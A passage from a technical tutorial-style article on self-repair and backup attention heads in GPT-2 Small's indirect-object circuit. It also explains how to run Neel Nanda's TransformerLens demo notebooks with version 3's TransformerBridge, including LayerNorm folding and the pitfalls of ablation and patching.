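Nanda leaves the explanation as an exercise, and later work has solved part of it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that L10H7 mainly does one thing across ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, L10H7 attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second " love", which raises the probability of " war". An ablation that kept only this mechanism preserved 76.9% of the head's effect.

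This explains L10H7's role. L9H9 predicts " Mary", and L10H7 suppresses that prediction. Without L9H9, the prediction is weaker, so L10H7 has less to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues removed all three name movers, L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the model's compensation for the loss, known as self-repair.

Backup heads such as L10H10 work differently. They attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when the copying stops. McDougall and colleagues could not fully identify the signal that backup heads respond to. For L10H7 and L11H10, much of that signal lies along the direction in the residual stream that raises the name's logit, but removing that direction made little difference to most backup heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also distinguishes the two kinds of head in another model, Pythia-410M. Cutting only the direct input from the ablated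 heads changed the copy-suppression heads but did not reproduce the backup heads' response.

The compensation is well established. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so they were in fact compensating.

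Gong and colleagues explain why the quick method was unlikely to find the backup heads. They prove that a completely dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant head on any measure computed one head at a time in the intact model. The best such measure ranked a backup above another head about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measuring how much each head's importance grew after they removed the name movers raised this to 94%.

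Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on general text. They found it in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Their estimate for LayerNorm is much higher than in the notebook. On the tokens where a head matters most, rescaling made up for around 30% of its direct effect on average, a figure they treat as only a rough guide. For one token's logit, with $S$ and $S'$ the scales before and after ablation, they derive

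$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. The first term helps to explain the discrepancy. In the notebook's milk prompt, " Mary" has a logit of 18.09, so for a 4.2% rescaling this term would be about 0.76. But rescaling raises " John" too, and most of the gain cancels in the logit difference. A small LayerNorm effect here doesn't mean that it will be small for someone who measures a single logit.

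Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later heads oppose the name movers even when nothing is ablated. On this account, self-repair is that opposition easing when the name movers are ablated, rather than a reaction to damage. The researchers moved the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 in steps from their values on one prompt towards their values on the same prompt with the names exchanged. Seven of the ten later heads they tested responded almost linearly, each opposing the name movers in proportion to their signal. L10H7 had a slope of −0.886, seven times the next largest.

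That fits L10H7 well but is less convincing for L10H10, whose slope was only −0.0175 even though it gained about 0.8 in Nanda's ablation. The results don't contradict each other, because exchanging names and zeroing a head are different interventions, but a full account of self-repair would need to explain both.

Nobody has established why models develop backups. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly disabling parts of a network, but this can't be the whole explanation because Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda tentatively propose that many layers can each improve the current guess. If one head doesn't move the name, the signal that a name is needed remains for a later head to act on. They found some support for this idea, since the backup heads sometimes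 move names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. However, induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to have backups, which counts against it.

### What the quick method can't establish

Eight prompts from four near-identical templates can reveal strong effects but can't show that the model always works this way. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) built IOI variants that changed features such as the number of people or the sentence structure. They ran an automated circuit search on each variant and tested the resulting circuits on other variants. Of the seven pairs they compared in GPT-2 Small, six transferred in only one direction and one in neither. Their circuits consist of connections chosen by an algorithm, so this result doesn't overturn Nanda's list of heads. Still, a reader who changes the template should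 repeat the analysis.

The result may also be specific to this copy of the model. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of heads that could carry the answer from one prompt to another. They found that it took three heads in GPT-2 Small but only two in each of five models with the same architecture trained with different random seeds, although all six models got between 98.9% and 99.8% of prompts right.

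The choice of corrupted prompt also limits the conclusions. Replacing " John" with " Mary" at position 10 changes both which name is repeated and where that name first appears. The notebook can't separate these two effects, and Wang and colleagues needed further prompts to show that position matters more. Nanda suggests also reversing the names in the first clause, and recommends comparing several kinds of corruption. All his patches copy clean activations into corrupted runs, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a low score from patching in this direction doesn't show that a head is unnecessary.

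Zero-ablation adds further uncertainty. Wang and colleagues found it noisy, so they instead replaced activations with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Ablating all three name movers this way lowered the logit difference by only 5%, whereas zeroing L9H9 alone lowers it by 18% in the notebook. The prompts also differ, so the ablation method may not be the only cause of the gap. Rushing and Nanda later advised avoiding zero-ablation or holding the LayerNorm scale fixed. Here, fixing the scale would hardly change the result, but using an average instead of zero might.

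The largest gap is that none of these experiments shows how the heads connect. Nanda infers the order from layers, positions and attention patterns, and says that patching identifies the parts of a circuit without showing how they fit together. Wang and colleagues tested the links with path patching, which changes what one component sends to another without changing the sender's other direct effects. When they altered only what the S-inhibition heads sent to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first " John" and the logit difference fell, which is direct evidence that these heads are connected.

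Wang and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives Mary the milk, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. A reader can run the same test in the notebook by changing the prompts and comparing the logits for the two names.

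## Running the notebooks today and learning from them

Nanda wrote both notebooks for early versions of his library, and its maintainers have since replaced the part that loads models. The old loader still works, but readers who switch to the new one need to make an extra call after loading, or some results will be wrong without any error appearing.

### From EasyTransformer to version 3

Nanda's 2022 demo was called `EasyTransformer_Demo.ipynb`, after the library's first name. By the end of that year the library had been renamed TransformerLens. piwheels' *transformer-lens*, a page on a site that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, dates version 0.2.0 to 25 December 2022 and version 1.0.0 to 16 January 2023. The new name came with other changes that can break old code. For anyone who still needs EasyTransformer, TransformerLens' *Getting Started* gives a command that installs it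 from a GitHub tag called `v1`. That tag is easy to confuse with package version 1.0.0, which already had the new name.

Version 1.1.0 followed on 4 February 2023. It added patching tools and the option to stop a run at an earlier layer, according to the release notes on Safety's *Transformer-lens* page. TransformerLens also lists a separate notebook on patching, *Activation Patching in TransformerLens*, as a companion to the Exploratory Analysis Demo.

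An early TransformerLens copy of the Main Demo, undated but written after the change of name, differs from the TransformerLens copy of January 2026 mainly in its setup:

| | Early copy | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the library from | GitHub | Python's package index |
| Attention plots | CircuitsVis, with PySvelte as a backup | CircuitsVis |
| Labels for tensor dimensions | torchtyping | jaxtyping |
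| Advice for beginners | none at the start | Callum McDougall's tutorial |
| Cell that caches only layer 0 patterns | no | yes |
| Saved output comes from | a GPU | a CPU |
| IOI logit differences | 4.276 and −2.738 | 4.276 and −2.738 |
| Loss after removing L0H8 | 4.117 | 5.453 |

PySvelte is Anthropic's library for interactive attention plots, and Alan Cooney based CircuitsVis on it. The early copy already describes PySvelte as unmaintained, and its install commands are commented out.

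Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, took over as primary maintainer in April 2024, and version 2.0.0 came out on 30 May. Meyer explains in *TransformerLens 2.0* that the release was mainly meant to promise stability. Some 1.x releases had broken code, mostly by renaming things, and he found several cases while updating old demos. From 2.0 onwards, only a new major version could remove a feature. The demos still needed some maintenance, and the *Releases* page lists work on their Colab compatibility under version 2.8.0, from October 2024.

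Jonah Larson became primary maintainer in February 2026 and announced version 3.0 on 17 April. Earlier versions loaded each model's weights into the library's own transformer implementation. This let the same analysis code work on every model, but contributors had to rebuild each new architecture inside the library, and any difference from the original could introduce a bug. The new class, `TransformerBridge`, keeps Hugging Face's code for the model and adds hook points through an adapter. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) says it supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families when 2.0 came out.

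### Loading GPT-2 Small in version 3

The TransformerLens copy of the Exploratory Analysis Demo from January 2026 sets four options when it loads the model. Three of them (`fold_ln`, `center_writing_weights` and `center_unembed`) are on by default, so this shorter version does the same:

```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained(
    "gpt2-small", refactor_factored_attn_matrices=True
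)
```

The equivalent with the new class, following the TransformerLens migration guide, is:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

device = utils.get_device()
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "openai-community/gpt2", device=device
)
model.enable_compatibility_mode(
    refactor_factored_attn_matrices=True
)
```

`enable_compatibility_mode()` turns on the same three options by default. The fourth is off by default, so it has to be set in the call. This option rewrites the matrices inside each head without changing what the head does, and the notebook's main results shouldn't depend on it. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, it is slow and matters only for specialised work on those matrices. For the Main Demo, `model.enable_compatibility_mode()` with no arguments is enough.

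The call changes the model's weights in place, and the only way to undo it is to reload the model. TransformerLens also warns against calling it twice on the same model, which is easy to do by accident in a notebook. Keeping the call in the same cell as the loading code avoids this, because rerunning the cell reloads the model first.

Compatibility mode also restores the hook names and shapes that the notebooks use. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is now called `blocks.0.hook_in`. The documentation is inconsistent about whether the old names work without the mode. The migration guide uses one on a bridge without mentioning it, but according to the compatibility page, the old names work only after the mode is enabled. Without the mode, `hook_z`, which holds the heads' outputs, has a single block of 768 numbers per position. The Exploratory Analysis Demo expects 12 heads with 64 numbers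 each, so its code for patching a single head would not work.

### Which results need the processed weights

A bridge loads GPT-2 with its original weights, so LayerNorm's learned scaling is still a separate step. This breaks Nanda's formula for direct logit attribution, in which a component $c_i$ adds $c_i \cdot u / s$ to the logit difference. With original weights, the final LayerNorm also multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a learned weight $w$ before the unembedding. Once the mean is out of the way, the correct contribution is

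$$\frac{c_i \cdot (w \odot u)}{s} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{c_i \cdot u}{s},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying number by number. Folding puts $w$ into the unembedding matrix, which makes the second formula correct.

For example, suppose the stream had two numbers instead of 768, a head wrote (1, −1), $w$ was (2, 0.5) and $u$ was (1, 1). Before dividing by the scale, the head contributes 1 × 2 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Leaving out $w$ gives 1 − 1 = 0, which makes the head seem irrelevant.

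In the Exploratory Analysis Demo, Nanda confirms that the contributions add up to the model's logit difference, a check that should catch this. If they don't add up on a bridge, the first thing to check is whether compatibility mode is on.

Other steps are less sensitive. Apart from rounding, the effects on GPT-2 follow from what the processing does:

| Step | With the original weights |
|---|---|
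| Loss, attention patterns, induction scores | the same |
| Activation patching scores | the same |
| A single logit, such as 18.09 for " Mary" | shifted, but differences between logits stay the same |
| Removing a head by setting it to zero | different |
| Logit lens and direct logit attribution | wrong |
| Copying scores | different |
| Output bias that favours " John" | missing |

Patching gives the same scores because the processing only removes a mean that every layer subtracts anyway and moves constants that are the same in the clean and corrupted runs. Individual logits shift because centring the unembedding matrix adds the same amount to all 50,257 logits at a given position, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

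Ablation is the least obvious case. Each value vector includes a constant bias $b_V$. A head's attention weights $a_j$ sum to 1, so it adds the same bias wherever it attends:

$$\sum_j a_j\,(x_j W_V + b_V) = \sum_j a_j\,x_j W_V + b_V$$

Here $x_j$ is the head's input at position $j$. Compatibility mode moves the constant from the value vectors into the attention layer's output bias, so setting the value vectors to zero removes only the part that depends on the text. With the original weights, the same hook also removes the constant. The two versions of the model therefore make different predictions after ablation, even though their predictions are identical when intact.

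This might explain why the loss after removing L0H8 differs between the two copies of the Main Demo. The starting loss and the IOI logit differences stayed the same, as they would if only the treatment of constants had changed. But the loss on the notebook's opening example also changed, from 4.1653 to 4.1758, and a change in bias folding wouldn't affect that number, so this explanation is only a guess.

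### Which version to run

For a first reading, it is simplest to leave the notebooks' loading code as it is. It uses `HookedTransformer`, the class that produced the printed numbers, which works throughout version 3. The class is deprecated, however, and TransformerLens' *Model Tables* page warns that the next major version will remove it. TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide describes it as in maintenance mode, with its full-model tests switched off because of a problem in the automated test system, so a change to its internals could introduce an error that nobody notices for a while.

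To stay closer to the notebooks' original setup, readers can install version 2 with `pip install 'transformer_lens~=2.0'`, TransformerLens's install command for Python 3.8 and 3.9. The notebooks' setup cells don't specify a version, so the results can change with a new release. Recording the exact version helps others reproduce the work.

New projects should use the bridge, because the maintainers are adding features there. Most of the notebooks' main calls carry over, including `run_with_cache`, `run_with_hooks` and `to_tokens`. The Main Demo's example that loads saved training checkpoints of a small model may be harder to convert, because the migration guide doesn't list a checkpoint option for the new loader. I would keep `HookedTransformer` for that example.

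The bridge is also new and has had serious bugs. In the summer of 2026, while adding support for a ByteDance model, a contributor found that the bridge's components stayed in training mode. In models configured with dropout, this could randomly disable parts of attention during ordinary runs, so the same prompt could give different results. The commit history of TransformerLens (*A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*) records the fix but not whether GPT-2 was affected. Running one prompt twice and comparing the logits is a quick test, especially useful on an early 3.x release.

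### Choosing a way to learn

The library's advice about where to start has changed. *Getting Started* puts the Main Demo first and the Exploratory Analysis Demo second, but in June 2026 TransformerLens listed McDougall's tutorial ahead of the Main Demo. That order suits most beginners better, because the Main Demo is mostly finished code, and someone can run every cell without finding out whether they could have written it.

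McDougall's tutorials are now part of ARENA, a training course for people who want to do technical AI safety work. They use TransformerLens and include exercises with solutions. As TransformerLens describes them, three chapters cover much of the same ground as Nanda's notebooks:

- **Coding GPT-2 from scratch** teaches the architecture that both notebooks assume the reader knows. Nanda made two videos to go with it.
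- **Introduction to mechanistic interpretability** teaches the library through a study of induction heads, which the Main Demo covers in one short search.
- **Indirect object identification** replicates the work of Wang and colleagues. It covers direct logit attribution and activation patching, as Nanda does, and adds path patching.

Path patching is the most important addition for someone who has finished the Exploratory Analysis Demo, because it tests the connections between heads that Nanda only infers. The solutions are also useful, since Nanda gives no answer to his exercise on L9H9.

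A reader who already programs in PyTorch and knows how attention works could reasonably start with the Exploratory Analysis Demo and look things up in the Main Demo. The exploratory notebook's description on the TransformerLens tutorials page ends with "Steal liberally from this!", and Nanda wrote its code to be easy to copy into other projects.

Nanda recommends starting with his Clean Transformer Demo to read the library's code. The demo is a minimal version of GPT-2 with the same activation names as `HookedTransformer`. It is still useful for seeing where each hook is, although a bridge runs Hugging Face's code underneath.

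### Two learners' accounts

In *Learning Mechanistic Interpretability on Transformers with EasyTransformer (now TransformerLens)*, Brian Muhia describes learning the library from Nanda's 2022 demo by rewriting the notebook and taking notes. He then used some of its tools to look for induction heads in another model that Nanda had trained, the eight-layer `SOLU-8l-old`. He also adapted one of Nanda's visualisation tools to view tokens. Muhia calls the repository open-ended, with "lots of incomplete work", so it is better evidence of how someone used the demo than of how well the method works. Still, rewriting the cells and then trying them on a new model is a sensible approach, because it exposes anything the reader copied without understanding.

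In his tutorial, Stefan Heimersheim uses the library on his own example, in which "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex" should continue with " Hart". He wrote the tutorial under the name StefanHex during the winter 2022 cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. He promises to get readers doing practical work in a weekend.

Heimersheim's method complements Nanda's in two ways. First, he mostly copies corrupted activations into a clean run, a direction of patching called noising that the Main Demo leaves out. When the residual stream at " Hart" after layer 6 was replaced with its value from a run where the surname was Carroll, the model predicted " Carroll", and " Hart" dropped to rank 1,920.

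Second, he changes one piece of information at a time: the surname, the first " Alex" or the second " Alex". Changing the surname reverses the answer, because the patched activation carries a different name. Changing a first name only brings the logit difference close to zero, because the model no longer has the information that the surname should follow. This contrast makes it easier to distinguish a patch that supplies a new answer from one that removes the clue to the old one.

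In GPT-2 the information moves gradually over several layers, so StefanHex switches to a two-layer model, `gelu-2l`, where the steps are easier to separate. L0H2 moves information about " Alex" to the position of " Hart". L1H6 then attends from the second " Alex" to " Hart" and copies it. This is the same two-step mechanism that Olsson and colleagues described for induction heads. The attention patterns he checks fit this mechanism, but he leaves a direct test of the connection between the heads for later. He also can't work out what L1H1 does, though patching suggests it helps. These open questions give a beginner a more realistic picture of research than a notebook whose author already knows the answer.

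Researchers have used the library much more widely. The gallery on the TransformerLens front page includes work on automated circuit discovery, on a model that plays the board game Othello, and on a circuit that completes Python documentation. These projects show that the tools are useful in research, but not that the researchers learned from either notebook.

### Taking the analysis to another model

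A natural next project is to repeat the Exploratory Analysis Demo on a different model. Version 3 makes loading one easy, but the prompts need checking with the new tokenizer, which may split " Mary" into several tokens and misalign the positions. The TransformerLens contributing guide warns that even closely related models can differ in whether they add a marker at the start of the text, and that their configuration files aren't always reliable. The safest test is to tokenize a short word and see whether the first token is the marker.

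Attribution needs the most care because the bridge can't fold LayerNorm into the weights for every architecture. According to TransformerLens' commit history, contributors turned folding off for models such as EXAONE 4.0, which normalizes each layer's output instead of its input. For these models, `enable_compatibility_mode()` won't make Nanda's attribution formula correct, and the learner has to account for the remaining scaling by hand. The learner can still check the result against the model's own logit difference, as Nanda does.
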